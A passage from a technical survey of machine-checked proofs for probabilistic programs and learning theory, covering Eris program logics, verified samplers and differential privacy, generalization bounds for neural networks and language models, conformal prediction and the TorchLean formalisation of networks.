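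Multiplying the three rejection probabilities would have given 1/64 directly, but credits are more useful when the risk depends on what has already happened. Take a hash function that assigns each new input a random value among 2³² possibilities. The first input cannot collide with an earlier one, but the thousandth could collide with any of the 999 before it. Adding these risks over 1,000 inputs bounds the probability of a collision at 499,500/2³², or about 0.012%. Aguirre and colleagues prove a version in which each new input uses the same amount of credit, here about 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. This is more than the early inputs need, and the hash function's specification stores the surplus for later ones, so a programmer using the function doesn't have to know how many inputs came before. Real hash functions are fixed formulas, so the bound depends on the assumption that they behave like random ones.

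### Programs that may never stop

Eris allows a program to run forever, as upper bounds in pGCL do. In another example, a program draws n from 0 to 3 and returns "true" if n is 0 or 1. Otherwise it draws a bit k, then returns "true" if n + k is 2, returns "false" if it is 3, and runs forever if it is 4.

Proving that the program never returns "false" requires a budget of 1/2 when n is 2 or 3 and none when n is 0 or 1, so the starting budget is the average, 1/4. A logic that required the worst-case budget for every value of n would need 1/2. The program also runs forever with probability 1/8, which Eris does not count as an error. A stricter version, Total Eris, does count it and needs a budget of 3/8.

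Total Eris can also prove that a program stops with probability 1. If the die sampler has no limit on retries, the proof can start with any positive budget. The budget quadruples at each rejection, so it reaches 1 after finitely many rejections, which completes the proof. The probability of running forever is therefore below every positive number, so it is 0.

Termination with probability 1 can be a weak guarantee, because the average number of steps may still be infinite. The theorem for Total Eris does not bound running times. Aguirre and colleagues verify a program that stops at its first step with probability 1/2, at its second with probability 1/3 if it is still running, at its third with probability 1/4, and so on. The probability that it is still running after k steps is 1/(k + 1), which shrinks to zero too slowly for the average number of steps to be finite.

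### When someone else chooses the inputs

A bound can also depend on how much the person supplying the inputs can see. *Oblivious Probabilistic Outcome Logic* (Chen, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a computer that keeps one of two memory pages in a fast cache. When someone requests the page that is not in the cache, called a miss, the computer fetches it and picks at random which page to keep. An opponent who sees these picks can cause a miss with every request, but one who has to write down all n requests in advance gets n misses with probability only 1/2ⁿ, about one in a million for n = 20.

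Values read from a list can depend on random draws even if the list was written in advance. Suppose a program tosses a coin x, reads one entry from the list if x is 0, and then, whatever x is, reads the next entry into z. If the list is 1, 0, then z always equals x, although the opponent wrote the list without seeing the coin. The logic of Chen and colleagues tracks which random draws may have leaked in this way. They wrote the proofs on paper and then formalised them in Lean with the help of Claude Code, an AI coding tool.

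### Exact samplers for continuous distributions

The theorem about the die sampler with limited retries shows only that the sampler probably returns something, so a program that always returned 0 would also satisfy it. To show that a program samples from a distribution μ, one proves the stronger specification that, for every bounded, non-negative function F, an initial budget equal to the average of F under μ is enough to leave a budget of F(t) when the program returns t.

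Two choices of F are enough to determine the probability of a discrete result t. If F is 1 at t and 0 elsewhere, the starting budget is μ(t), which is enough to exclude t, so the program returns t with probability at most μ(t). If F is 0 at t and 1 elsewhere, the same argument shows that the program returns something else with probability at most 1 − μ(t). If the program also terminates with probability 1, it returns t with probability exactly μ(t).

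*Verifying Exact Samplers for Continuous Distributions with a Discrete Program Logic* (De Medeiros, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends this idea to real numbers. Its samplers generate the binary digits of a random number only when other code reads them, so nothing is rounded. To find the larger of two uniform numbers, for example, the program compares them digit by digit until they differ. In the paper's logic, Continuous Eris, a run of k steps can read at most k digits, so the proof can fix enough digits in advance and replace the integral of F with a finite sum. This works only if runs that never end can be ignored, so Continuous Eris cannot prove termination. The Rocq development also assumes two standard facts about integrals that its library lacked.

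*Iris in Lean* (September 2026), by de Medeiros, Soeser and colleagues, removes the restriction. The Eris logics are built on the Iris framework, and moving Iris from Rocq to Lean made Mathlib's measure theory available. A team of AI agents produced a first Lean version of Total Eris within a few days. The researchers then defined measurable sets of program expressions and replaced the sums in the semantics with Lebesgue integrals. They call the new logic Continuous Total Eris.

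For example, a uniform draw between 0 and 1 is irrational with probability 1, so a proof should be able to exclude every rational number without increasing the error bound. The older logic used Riemann integrals, which do not exist for a function that is 1 at every rational number and 0 elsewhere. In the new logic, Mathlib's existing theorem that countable sets have length zero completes the proof.

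The largest example is Karney's algorithm for the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Draw a whole number k ≥ 0 with probability proportional to e^(−k/2), and keep it with probability e^(−k(k−1)/2).
2. Draw x uniformly between 0 and 1, and keep it with probability e^(−x(2k+x)/2).
3. Return k + x with a random sign.

If either of the first two steps rejects its draw, the algorithm starts again. When the three factors are multiplied, their exponents add up to −(k + x)²/2, the exponent in the normal density at k + x. An attempt succeeds with probability about 0.49, so the budget can nearly double at each restart, and termination follows as it did for the die. De Medeiros, Liu and colleagues had already used Continuous Eris to verify that the algorithm is correct if it stops. In the new logic, de Medeiros, Soeser and colleagues prove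 that it is correct and terminates with probability 1.

The new logic describes languages that handle random real numbers directly, and its designers regard these languages as idealised models. Continuous Eris can prove less, but it applies to code that actually produces the digits of such numbers.

### Four tail bounds for one sampler

A tail bound limits the probability that a sample falls far from the centre of its distribution. For the normal sampler, de Medeiros, Soeser and colleagues prove four tail bounds, each stating that a budget of B(t) is enough to show that the result lies within t of 0. The proofs rely mostly on existing Mathlib results and together take under 300 lines.

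| Inequality | B(t) | At 3 standard deviations | At 6 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov | √(2/π) / t | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Chebyshev | 1/t² | 0.11 | 0.028 |
| Chernoff | e^(−t²/2) | 0.011 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Mills | √(2/π) e^(−t²/2) / t | 0.0030 | 2.03 × 10⁻⁹ |
| True probability | – | 0.0027 | 1.97 × 10⁻⁹ |

All four bounds are correct, but at 3 standard deviations Markov's is about a hundred times the true probability, while Mills's is only about 10% too high. Markov's inequality uses only the average distance from 0, and Chebyshev's only the variance. The other two use the shape of the normal distribution, so they fall rapidly as the true probability does. A proof checker accepts any correctly proved bound, however loose, so someone who needs to prove a failure rate of one in a million has to choose an inequality that is tight enough.

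### Noise for privacy

Samplers like these matter in differential privacy, which limits how much a published result can reveal about any one person. Let A be a randomised algorithm that takes a dataset and publishes a result. A is ε-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data and every set S of results,

P(A(D) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) in S).

With ε = 0.1, adding or removing one person can raise the probability of any result by at most 10.5%.

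A standard way to publish a count is to add noise from the Laplace distribution, with density (ε/2) e^(−ε|x|). Adding or removing one person changes the count by at most 1, so the density at any published value changes by a factor of at most e^ε. But with ε = 0.1, the published count is off by more than 30 with probability e⁻³, or about 5%. An error that size hardly matters for a count of 10,000 but makes a count of 20 useless. De Medeiros, Liu and colleagues prove an accuracy bound of this kind for their Laplace sampler.

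The privacy argument assumes exact real numbers, but computers usually round to one of finitely many floating-point numbers. As an exaggerated example, suppose rounding leaves only noise values that are multiples of 0.3. A true count of 10 can then produce the result 10.3, but a true count of 11 cannot, because the noise would have to be −0.7. Anyone who sees 10.3 can therefore rule out 11. The right-hand side of the definition is zero for that result, so the inequality fails for every ε. Actual floating-point numbers are much more closely spaced, but the spacing is uneven, and similar gaps can leak private information.

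Whole-number noise avoids the problem because a program can generate it exactly. SampCert, a Lean library with over 12,000 lines of proof, contains verified samplers for Laplace and Gaussian noise, including the discrete Gaussian, the whole-number version of the normal distribution. It also has a general definition of differential privacy and theorems for combining private algorithms into larger ones.

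Gaussian noise needs a modified definition of differential privacy. Its density falls so quickly that, for extreme results, the ratio of their densities under two neighbouring datasets has no upper limit. Zero-concentrated differential privacy instead bounds certain averages of the ratio, to which rare, very revealing results can contribute only a little. SampCert proves key results about this definition too. According to the *SampCert* page in Reservoir, the index of Lean packages, the proofs use advanced Mathlib theorems such as the Poisson summation formula.

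Reservoir lists SampCert as deployed in the AWS Clean Rooms Differential Privacy service. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, offers the service to organisations that want to query shared data, for instance about advertising campaigns or clinical research, without exposing individuals.

Differential privacy is an unusually robust guarantee because it holds for every dataset. Its only probabilities come from the program's own random draws, so it does not require the data to be i.i.d. or the future to resemble the past. But the software around the samplers in a private service must also limit how much one person can change each result and how many questions people can ask, and a proof that a sampler produces the correct noise does not cover that software.

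### Why these programs are provable

The programs in these proofs are short, and every line has a purpose. In Karney's algorithm, each rejection supplies a missing factor of the normal density. In the die sampler, the test for 6 and 7 keeps the accepted numbers equally likely. A proof has to state what is true, or how much budget is left, at each point in the program, and the purpose of the line there usually suggests what to state.

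A trained neural network is also a program with an exact meaning, and the same rules apply to it. But training sets its weights, often millions or billions of them, and nobody can say in advance what each one is for. Applying the rules mechanically does not help much either, because a network with 1,000 units that each switch on or off can have up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ cases. Decision diagrams would probably merge few of these cases, because the weights lack the symmetry of the array example. An alternative is to bound the model's error rate from its mistakes on a sample, without considering how it works.

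## Bounding error on new data from a sample

The simplest way to bound a model's error rate is to test the model on examples that played no part in its training. Suppose it gets a share e of n i.i.d. test examples wrong. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the examples, its true error rate is at most

e + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n)).

With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the square root is 0.012. A model that gets 1% of the test examples wrong therefore has a true error rate of at most 2.2%.

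Hoeffding's inequality allows for error rates near one half, where chance variation is largest, so an exact binomial calculation is tighter for a model that rarely errs. For 100 errors in 10,000 test examples, it gives an upper bound of about 1.18%, the highest true error rate at which a test would produce 100 or fewer errors with probability at least 5%. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) point out in *Bound to Disagree* that no bound based on the number of errors can be tighter than this.

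Neither calculation depends on the size of the model, so a huge network gets the same margin as a two-line program. The margin holds only if nobody chooses or adjusts the model after seeing the test examples.

### Allowing for the choice of model

Training breaks that condition because it picks a model for its performance on the training examples. Suppose 1,000 classifiers guess at random between two labels on 100 examples. Each has a true error rate of 50%, but the luckiest will typically get about 66 examples right. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to that classifier as if it had been chosen before seeing the examples gives a margin of 12 percentage points and an upper bound on the error rate of 34% + 12% = 46%, which is below the true rate of 50%.

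The remedy is to make the bound hold for all the candidates at once. For a single model, the probability that the true error rate exceeds the observed one by more than ε is at most e^(−2ε²n). For a finite class H of models, the probability that this happens to at least one of them is at most |H| times as large. Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives

gap ≤ √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n)).

For the 1,000 guessers, the margin rises to 0.22, and the new bound of 56% is true. The bound applies however the model was chosen, since it covers every model that could have been chosen.

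Bagnall and Stewart (2019), in *Certifying the True Error*, proved this bound in Rocq and applied it to small neural networks that read handwritten digits. They model the procedure as a probabilistic program that draws a training set, passes it to an arbitrary training function, and keeps only the runs in which the gap exceeds ε. The program's total mass is the probability of failure. Because the training function is arbitrary, they could train the networks in TensorFlow without assuming anything about its code.

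The networks had one hidden layer of ten units and about 7,900 weights. The training set had 240,000 examples and the test set had 40,000. Each bound fails with probability at most one in a billion.

| Precision of weights | Size of model | Training accuracy | Accuracy proved from training data | Accuracy proved from test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 15,944 bits | 92.5% | 77% | 91% |
| 16 bits | 127,104 bits | 95.8% | 53% | 94% |

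The cruder network is less accurate but gets a better bound from training data, because far fewer networks of its kind are possible. Test data give much better bounds for both networks. Bagnall and Stewart still see uses for the training bound. It needs no test set, which helps when data are scarce, and nobody can spoil it by tuning the model on the test examples.

A small unverified program measured the 92.5% accuracy by running the network on the examples and counting the correct answers. The Rocq development also takes its floating-point operations and two textbook inequalities as axioms.

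### When the bound becomes vacuous

A network with 10,000 weights of 16 bits takes 160,000 bits to describe, so ln|H| = 160,000 × ln 2, or about 110,900. With 60,000 training examples and 95% confidence, the bound on the gap is

√(110,907 / 120,000) = 0.96.

If the network gets more than 4% of its training examples wrong, the bound on its error rate exceeds 100%. Such a bound is vacuous, meaning true but too weak to exclude anything. Even if the network made no training errors, the bound would be 96%, which is higher than the 90% error rate of random guessing among ten digits.

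The bound depends mainly on the number of model bits per example. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 requires about 35 examples for every bit, so a model with a billion 16-bit weights would need more than 500 billion independent examples.

The true gap is often tiny. In Bagnall and Stewart's experiment, training and test accuracy differed by only 0.1 percentage points. The bound is loose because it has to cover every possible setting of the weights, including ones that memorise the training labels and that training would never reach.

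### Rademacher complexity

Counting models treats two networks as different even if they give almost the same answers. Rademacher complexity instead measures how well a class of models can match random noise. Toss a fair coin for each example to get a sign sᵢ of +1 or −1, then look for the model whose losses line up best with the signs:

R = E[ sup (1/n) Σ sᵢ f(zᵢ) ].

In this formula, f(z) is the loss of a model on example z, sup is the least upper bound over all models in the class, and the expectation is over both the signs and the sample. If the class contains only one model, R is 0, because the signs average to 0. If all losses are 1 or −1 and every pattern of signs matches the losses of some model, R is 1, and the sample gives no information about new data.

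Sonoda, Kasaura and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, formalised the resulting bound. If all losses lie between −b and b, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every model in the class has a gap of at most

2R + b√(2 ln(1/δ) / n).

Let Φ be the largest gap of any model in the class on the sample drawn. The proof has three steps:

1. **Symmetrisation.** The expected loss on new data is the average loss on a second, imaginary sample. The expected value of Φ is therefore at most the expected largest difference between a model's averages on the two samples. Swapping an example with its counterpart in the other sample leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so coin tosses can decide the swaps. This puts a random sign in front of each pair's difference. Treating the two samples separately then gives E[Φ] ≤ 2R.
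2. **Bounded differences.** Replacing one example changes every model's average loss by at most 2b/n, so it changes Φ by at most 2b/n.
3. **McDiarmid's inequality.** A function of independent examples with this property rarely rises far above its mean. Here, the probability that Φ exceeds E[Φ] by t or more is at most e^(−nt²/(2b²)). Setting this equal to δ gives the square-root term.

For example, in a linear model, let the label y be 1 or −1, the score be the inner product w·x of the weights and the input, and the loss be −y(w·x), which is low when the score is large and has the right sign. Suppose no input is longer than X and no weight vector is longer than W. For given coin tosses, the best weight vector points along the signed sum of the examples. The random signs cancel most of this sum, so its average length is at most X√n instead of Xn, and R is at most XW/√n.

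With X = W = 1 and 10,000 examples, R is at most 0.01, and the losses lie between −1 and 1. At 95% confidence, the gap is at most 0.020 + 0.024 = 0.044. If the losses were known to lie between 0 and 1 and R were still 0.01, the second term would halve, giving a bound of 0.032.

The bound depends on the lengths of the input and weight vectors, not on the number of weights. A linear model with a million weights also gets a bound of 0.044, whereas counting its possible 16-bit settings would give about 47 for the same losses. But the lengths are not always small. An image of 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1 can have length 28, and scaling it down may require larger weights.

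For deep networks, the corresponding bounds depend on the sizes of all the weight matrices and are usually vacuous. Bazinet and colleagues evaluated one on a digit classifier and got an upper bound of about 314 million percent on the error rate.

### Conditions that textbooks leave out

The proof takes the expectation of Φ, a supremum over a possibly uncountable set of models. Such a supremum may not be measurable even if every loss is, and its expectation may then be undefined. Sonoda and colleagues first prove the theorem for countable classes, then extend it to separable ones, in which a countable set of models comes close enough to all the others. For example, if the loss depends continuously on the weights, the supremum over rational weights equals the supremum over all real ones.

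In *Null Measurability at the Symmetrization Interface in VC Learning*, Gupta (2026) studies the same step in an older theory based on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way. The proof there needs the probability that some model does noticeably worse on the second sample than on the first. This "bad event" is a projection of a measurable set of triples (model, first sample, second sample), and projections of measurable sets need not be measurable.

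Gupta gives an example in which the bad event is not measurable. Let A be a set of real numbers that is a projection of this kind but not measurable in the ordinary (Borel) sense. The class contains a model that labels every number 0 and, for each member of A, a model that labels only that member 1. The true label is always 0. With one training number x and one new number y, some model is right on x and wrong on y exactly when y is in A and differs from x. The bad event, like A, is therefore not Borel measurable.

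Projections of this kind differ from a measurable set only within a set of probability zero, so the bad event still has a definite probability and the proof works. Gupta checked the main results in Lean. These results apply whenever the prediction is a measurable function of the weights and the input together. Ordinary neural networks meet this condition, so it is unlikely to cause trouble in practice, though Lean still requires a proof of it.

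### Faster rates and larger libraries

The bounds so far shrink in proportion to 1/√n, so halving the gap takes four times as much data. For many regression problems, the error falls in proportion to 1/n. Proving this requires using the fact that a good learner ends up close to the best model, and that losses vary much less among models near the best one than across the whole class.

*AI4SLT* (Zhang, Lee and Liu, 2026) adds the tools for this kind of argument in about 30,000 lines of Lean. One is a concentration theorem: if a function of independent standard normal variables changes by at most L times the distance its input moves, it differs from its mean by t or more with probability at most 2e^(−t²/(2L²)). Unlike McDiarmid's inequality, this does not require bounded data. Another is Dudley's theorem, which bounds the largest fluctuation over a class using the number of balls of each radius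 needed to cover the class. In r dimensions, covering a ball of radius 1 takes at most (1 + 2/ε)^r balls of radius ε. For r = 10 and ε = 0.1, the logarithm of this number is about 30, compared with 110,900 in the vacuous example.

One application of these tools is linear regression with normal noise of variance v. If the n sample inputs span r dimensions, the average squared error of the fitted values is at most C₁vr/n with probability at least 1 − e^(−C₂r), for some positive constants C₁ and C₂. This bounds the error only at the sample inputs, and extending it to new inputs requires another theorem.

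The Lean statement gives no values for the constants C₁ and C₂, and the order of its quantifiers, as printed, allows them to depend on n and on the particular regression problem. The printed statement is therefore much weaker than the textbook theorem, because for any single problem a large enough C₁ and a small enough C₂ satisfy the inequality without any learning theory. The proof uses bounds with explicit constants, but getting a numerical bound would require extracting them and restating the theorem.

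The project took about 500 hours of supervised work with the AI model Claude Opus 4.5. The AI proved about 15% of the results alone, and another 15% needed a person to step in. Zhang and colleagues describe three false statements that the AI missed in several rounds of reviewing its work. It kept failing to prove them and proposing bigger rewrites until people found counterexamples. The researchers recommend that people check every statement before anyone tries to prove it.

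Research results now sometimes arrive with Lean proofs. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Rates for Multiclass PAC Learning*, show that if the best model in a class has error rate L, a learner can come within about

√(L d₁/n) + d₂/n

of it, where d₁ and d₂ generalise the VC dimension to more than two labels. They also prove that no learner can do better in general, up to logarithmic factors. Suppose both dimensions are 100, n is a million and L is 0.01%. The formula gives 0.02%, while a bound that ignored L would give about 1%. But these are rates, not certificates. With the logarithmic factors from the theorem, the two terms become 0.6% and 2.2%, and an unspecified constant still multiplies them.

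### PAC-Bayes bounds and short descriptions

The finite-class bound treats all models alike. PAC-Bayes bounds allow the user to favour some of them, through a distribution P over models that is fixed before the data arrive. Training then produces another distribution Q. (The literature calls Q a posterior, but it need not come from Bayes' rule.) With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate of a model drawn at random from Q exceeds its training error, on average over Q, by at most

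√((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / (2n)).

The divergence KL(Q‖P) is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over models h drawn from Q, and it is small if training keeps Q close to P. If Q puts all its probability on a single model h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)). When P is uniform over a finite class H, this equals ln|H|, and the result matches the finite-class bound apart from a small extra term. If P instead assigns probability of about 2^(−C) to a model with a C-bit description, the divergence is about C ln 2, so a huge network can have a good bound if it has a short description.

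One way to get a short description is to fix a language model's weights and optimise only its prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or word fragments), there are 50,000²⁰ possible prompts of 20 tokens, and the finite-class bound on the gap is 0.33 for 1,000 examples. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) tightens bounds for prompts by choosing a more informative P. If the chosen prompt's description under P took 3 bits per token, the bound would fall to about 0.15.

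### Bounds for large networks

Bazinet and colleagues bound the error of a large network through a simpler surrogate. Wherever the network is wrong, either the surrogate is wrong too or the two disagree, so

error of network ≤ error of surrogate + rate of disagreement.

A PAC-Bayes or compression bound limits the error of the surrogate. The rate at which the surrogate and the network disagree can be bounded like a test error, but without labels, because measuring it only requires comparing their predictions. This does not require modifying the network.

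The sum can be much larger than the true error, because when the surrogate is wrong and the network is right, the mistake counts both as an error and as a disagreement. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, one surrogate had a bound of 20% and the network it certified had a bound of 35%, although the network was far more accurate.

The tightest results also depend heavily on held-out data. The best surrogate was trained on a random part of the training set and tested on the rest. The compressed and PAC-Bayes surrogates started from a network trained on part of the data, and their bounds used only the remainder. On CIFAR10, the compressed surrogates improved little, if at all, on that starting network. On MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, the method set aside about 10,800 images for measuring disagreement. With labels for those images, the binomial calculation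 would bound the network's error rate at about 0.7%, compared with 1.79% from the best surrogate. The method is therefore most useful when labels are expensive, or for checking that a compressed copy of a model still behaves like the original. For two language models, 4-bit copies disagreed with the originals on at most about 2% of new inputs.

In *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*, Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026) analyse the training algorithm instead. An algorithm is stable if replacing one training example barely changes the resulting model's loss, and a stable algorithm has a small gap on average. Their software replaces the weights with intervals and follows these through every training step. The final intervals contain every model that training could have produced with up to k of the examples replaced. The software uses these intervals to calculate how far the loss could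 change.

This covers only datasets close to the one observed, so the paper gives more distant datasets exponentially less weight and proves a theorem that extends the result to the whole distribution. With the default settings and 95% confidence, the theorem multiplies the computed stability by about 3.9, whatever the sample size. It bounds the average gap over all training sets that might have been drawn, so the gap on the actual training set could be larger.

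The experiments covered image classifiers and small classifiers that take a language model's internal representation of a text as input. The bounds were orders of magnitude tighter than earlier ones with the same guarantee, but loosened as networks got deeper or training got longer. Some older estimates look tighter because they replace worst cases with numerical approximations. In one experiment, such an estimate consistently fell below the true gap.

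For language models, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, bound the effect of fine-tuning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. They treat the base model as given, so only the update needs a description. If the update takes C bits and the model writes k replies to each of m training prompts, then with probability at least 1 − δ its accuracy on new prompts is lower than its training accuracy by at most

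(1 + 1/√k) √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / (2m)).

With 10,000 prompts, 16 replies to each and 95% confidence, an update of 100 bits gives a margin of 0.08, while one of 10,000 bits gives 0.74. Ordinary fine-tuning changes far too many numbers to give a useful margin. Zhu and colleagues therefore fine-tune a "teacher" in the usual way and train a "student" to imitate it, using an update with very few adjustable numbers, which they then round. The student keeps 84–97% of the teacher's performance. The theorem holds for any method of finding the update, so the teacher's size does not affect the margin.

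The bounds exceed the base model's accuracy by 9–51%, so they certify that a very small update improved the model. The theorem requires the base model to be independent of the training prompts. It would not apply if those problems were in the model's original training data, which is a real risk with public datasets.

Bounds on a language model's general ability to predict text are much weaker. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures a model's complexity by the number of internal features it uses, about 24,000 for GPT-2 Small, instead of by its weights. With 200,000 calibration examples, the bound on the average loss per token is 14.84 bits, equivalent to guessing uniformly among about 29,000 tokens. Guessing uniformly over the whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 15.62 bits, and the model's measured loss is 7.37 bits, equivalent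 to guessing among about 165 tokens. With 32,000 calibration examples, the bound was vacuous.

| Source | Quantity bounded | Proved bound | Measured value | Machine-checked proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagnall and Stewart | Error rate, 2-bit digit network | 23% | 7.4% | Yes, in Rocq |
| Bazinet and colleagues | Error rate, MNIST | 1.79% | 0.50% | None reported |
| Bazinet and colleagues | Error rate, CIFAR10 | 17.4% | 5.8% | None reported |
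| Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker | Average gap over training sets | Plotted as curves, with no headline figure | Below the curves | None reported |
| Zhu and colleagues | Accuracy of fine-tuned language models | Within 6–11% of measured accuracy | Varies by task | None reported |
| *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* | Loss per token, Gemma-2B | 13.60 bits | 6.43 bits | None reported |

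The inequalities behind most of these bounds are no harder to prove than those already in the Lean libraries, so machine-checked proofs of the bounds seem feasible. Checking the data handling and numerical software would take more work.

### Conformal prediction

All these bounds describe how often a model is wrong, but they do not help a user who must act on a single prediction. Conformal prediction replaces the model's single answer with a set that contains the right answer with a chosen probability, such as 90%.

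*Uncertainty Quantification for Neurosymbolic Programs via Compositional Conformal Prediction* (Ramalingam, Park and Bastani, 2024) describes the usual procedure. The model gives every possible label a score, and the prediction set contains all labels with a score of at least τ. A calibration set of labelled examples that the model has not seen determines τ. With 99 such examples and a target of 90%, τ can be the tenth lowest score among the correct labels.

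The guarantee follows from counting ranks. Adding the new example to the 99 gives 100 scores for correct labels. If the examples are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The prediction set misses the correct label only if the new score is below τ, which puts it among the 10 lowest of the 100. This has probability 10% if there are no ties, and ties can only lower it.

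The argument holds even for a poor model, but poor scores make the sets large, and in the worst case they contain every label. Examples are always exchangeable if they are i.i.d., but generally not if their distribution changes over time. *From predictions to confidence intervals* (2025) gives the corresponding theorem for full conformal prediction, which needs no separate calibration set but repeats the calculation for every candidate answer.

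Prediction sets can also pass through a program. Ramalingam and colleagues give the example of counting the people near the left edge of a photograph. The detector found one person, but there were two. The researchers replaced each detection with a set of possibilities and followed those sets through the program, which gave a count between 0 and 2. A separately calibrated range for the count was 1 to 3, so the final answer was the overlap, 1 or 2. If each range misses the true count at most 5% of the time, both contain it at least 90% of the time.

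*Calibrated for Which Policy?* (2026) adapts conformal prediction to cases where a new way of choosing actions changes the distribution of the data. It proves versions of several supporting results in Lean for distributions with finitely many values, but it takes the central conformal inequality from earlier work and does not prove it in Lean.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, contrasts conformal prediction with formal verification. Formal verification covers every case in a specified set. A conformal guarantee needs no specification of the inputs but holds only with a certain probability, so the survey treats neither method as a stronger version of the other.

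That probability is an average over random draws of both the calibration set and the new input. With 99 calibration examples, the coverage a user gets varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so an unlucky set might give 85%. With 999 examples, the standard deviation is about 1 point.

The coverage guarantee is an average over inputs, however large the calibration set is. Suppose that 10% of a hospital's scans come from an old machine and the rest from a new one, and that the prediction sets always contain the right diagnosis for scans from the new machine and never for scans from the old one. Coverage is then exactly 90%, the guaranteed level, but it is zero for every patient scanned on the old machine. Calibrating each machine separately would give 90% coverage for each, but that would still be an average over the patients scanned on that machine.

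## Neural networks and learning algorithms as formal objects

A proof about a particular trained network, unlike a bound from test data, needs a definition of the function that the network's weights compute. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) supplies such definitions in Lean. Its framework, TorchLean, lets users write networks much as they would in PyTorch, a popular library for building and training them.

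### Tensors and graphs

A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of axes. A list has one axis, a matrix has two, and a batch of colour images has four: image, colour channel, row and column. PyTorch checks that shapes fit together only when the program runs, whereas TorchLean makes the shape part of a tensor's type. Each of its tensors is either a single number or a function that gives a smaller tensor for each position along the first axis. A 3 × 4 matrix, for example, is a function that gives a list of four numbers for each of three positions.

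A layer is then a function from one tensor type to another. A linear layer with a 3 × 4 weight matrix W and a bias b turns four numbers into three:

outputᵢ = bᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ xⱼ.

Connecting this layer to one that expects five inputs is a type error in Lean, so theorems about networks do not need a hypothesis that the shapes match.

A network is a graph of operations. Each node has an operation, a list of the earlier nodes that supply its inputs, and an output shape. Since nodes can refer only to earlier nodes, the graph has no cycles, and evaluating the nodes in order gives each one exactly one value. The meaning of a graph G, written ⟦G⟧, is the resulting function from inputs and weights to outputs.

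A fixed computation graph cannot represent a loop whose number of iterations depends on the data. Users can unroll a recurrent network to a fixed number of steps, but a chatbot that keeps writing until it produces a stop marker has no step count set in advance. A graph can therefore represent how the chatbot computes its next token, but not its whole reply.

### One graph, several kinds of number

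Here is a graph with three operations, where the weight w is 2, the bias b is −1, and ReLU is the function that replaces negative numbers with 0:

1. z = wx + b
2. h = ReLU(z)
3. y = h × x

The graph leaves open what kind of number x is, so TorchLean can evaluate the same graph over real numbers, 32-bit floating-point numbers, or intervals.

| Node | Real numbers, x = 0.6 | 32-bit floats, x = 0.6 | Intervals, x from −1 to 1 |
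|---|---|---|---|
| z | 0.2 | 0.20000005 | −3 to 1 |
| h | 0.2 | 0.20000005 | 0 to 1 |
| y | 0.12 | 0.12000003 | −1 to 1 |

The second column differs from the first because 0.6 has no exact 32-bit representation. The third column covers every input from −1 to 1 at once. Its last range is loose, as often happens when a variable appears twice. The range includes negative values, but y is never negative because h is 0 whenever x is below 0.5.

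These are three different functions, so a theorem about "the network" must specify which one it covers. The proof must also be about the graph that the user's program produces. George and colleagues prove that the translation from program to graph preserves meaning for a simple class of programs without branching, and leave arbitrary TorchLean programs to future work.

### Masks and broadcasting

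Language models rely on an operation called attention, in which each token collects information from other tokens. Every token has a query, a key and a value, each of them a list of numbers. With these as the rows of matrices Q, K and V, attention is

softmax_M(QKᵀ/√d) V,

where d is the length of a query. QKᵀ contains a score for every pair of tokens. The softmax exponentiates the scores in each row and divides them by their total, which gives weights that sum to 1. The mask M lists the permitted pairs, and forbidden pairs get weight exactly 0. In a model that writes text from left to right, the mask lets each token use only itself and earlier tokens.

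Suppose three tokens have equal attention scores and values 1, 2 and 9. With the causal mask, the outputs are 1, 1.5 and 4. If a bug removes the mask, the second output is also 4, and it changes whenever the third token does. During training, the model has to predict the third token from the first two, so the bug exposes the answer. The training loss would be very low, but the model would write badly, because the next token doesn't exist yet when the model has to generate it.

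A common way to implement a mask is to add a large negative number, such as −10,000, to the forbidden scores. This usually works, but if the mask forbids every token in a row, all the row's scores fall by the same amount and the softmax gives the same weights as it would without a mask. An exact definition of the mask exposes such cases.

Broadcasting, which stretches a small tensor to fit a larger one, causes similar trouble. Suppose a classifier gives example i the score Xᵢⱼ for class j and should then add the class bias bⱼ. If the program adds bᵢ instead, all the scores for an example shift by the same amount, so the bias never changes a prediction. The output still has the right shape and looks plausible.

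Shape types catch this mistake if there are 32 examples and 10 classes, but not if there are 10 of each, because the correct and incorrect versions then have the same type. TorchLean makes every broadcast an explicit operation with its own definition, so one can try to prove that the result is Xᵢⱼ + bⱼ, but someone has to think to state that property. Without such a check, a proof that the classifier is robust could be valid but describe the wrong classifier. George and colleagues have collected small test cases for these and other silent errors, including out-of-date cached values and inconsistent padding.

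Some of TorchLean's theorems are weaker than they sound. One states that FlashAttention, a fast method that computes attention in blocks to reduce memory traffic on graphics chips, equals ordinary masked attention. But the formal FlashAttention operator, as printed in the paper, is defined as ordinary attention, so Lean accepts the theorem immediately. The theorem justifies replacing one operator with the other inside a graph, and George and colleagues state explicitly that it does not verify any code for graphics chips.

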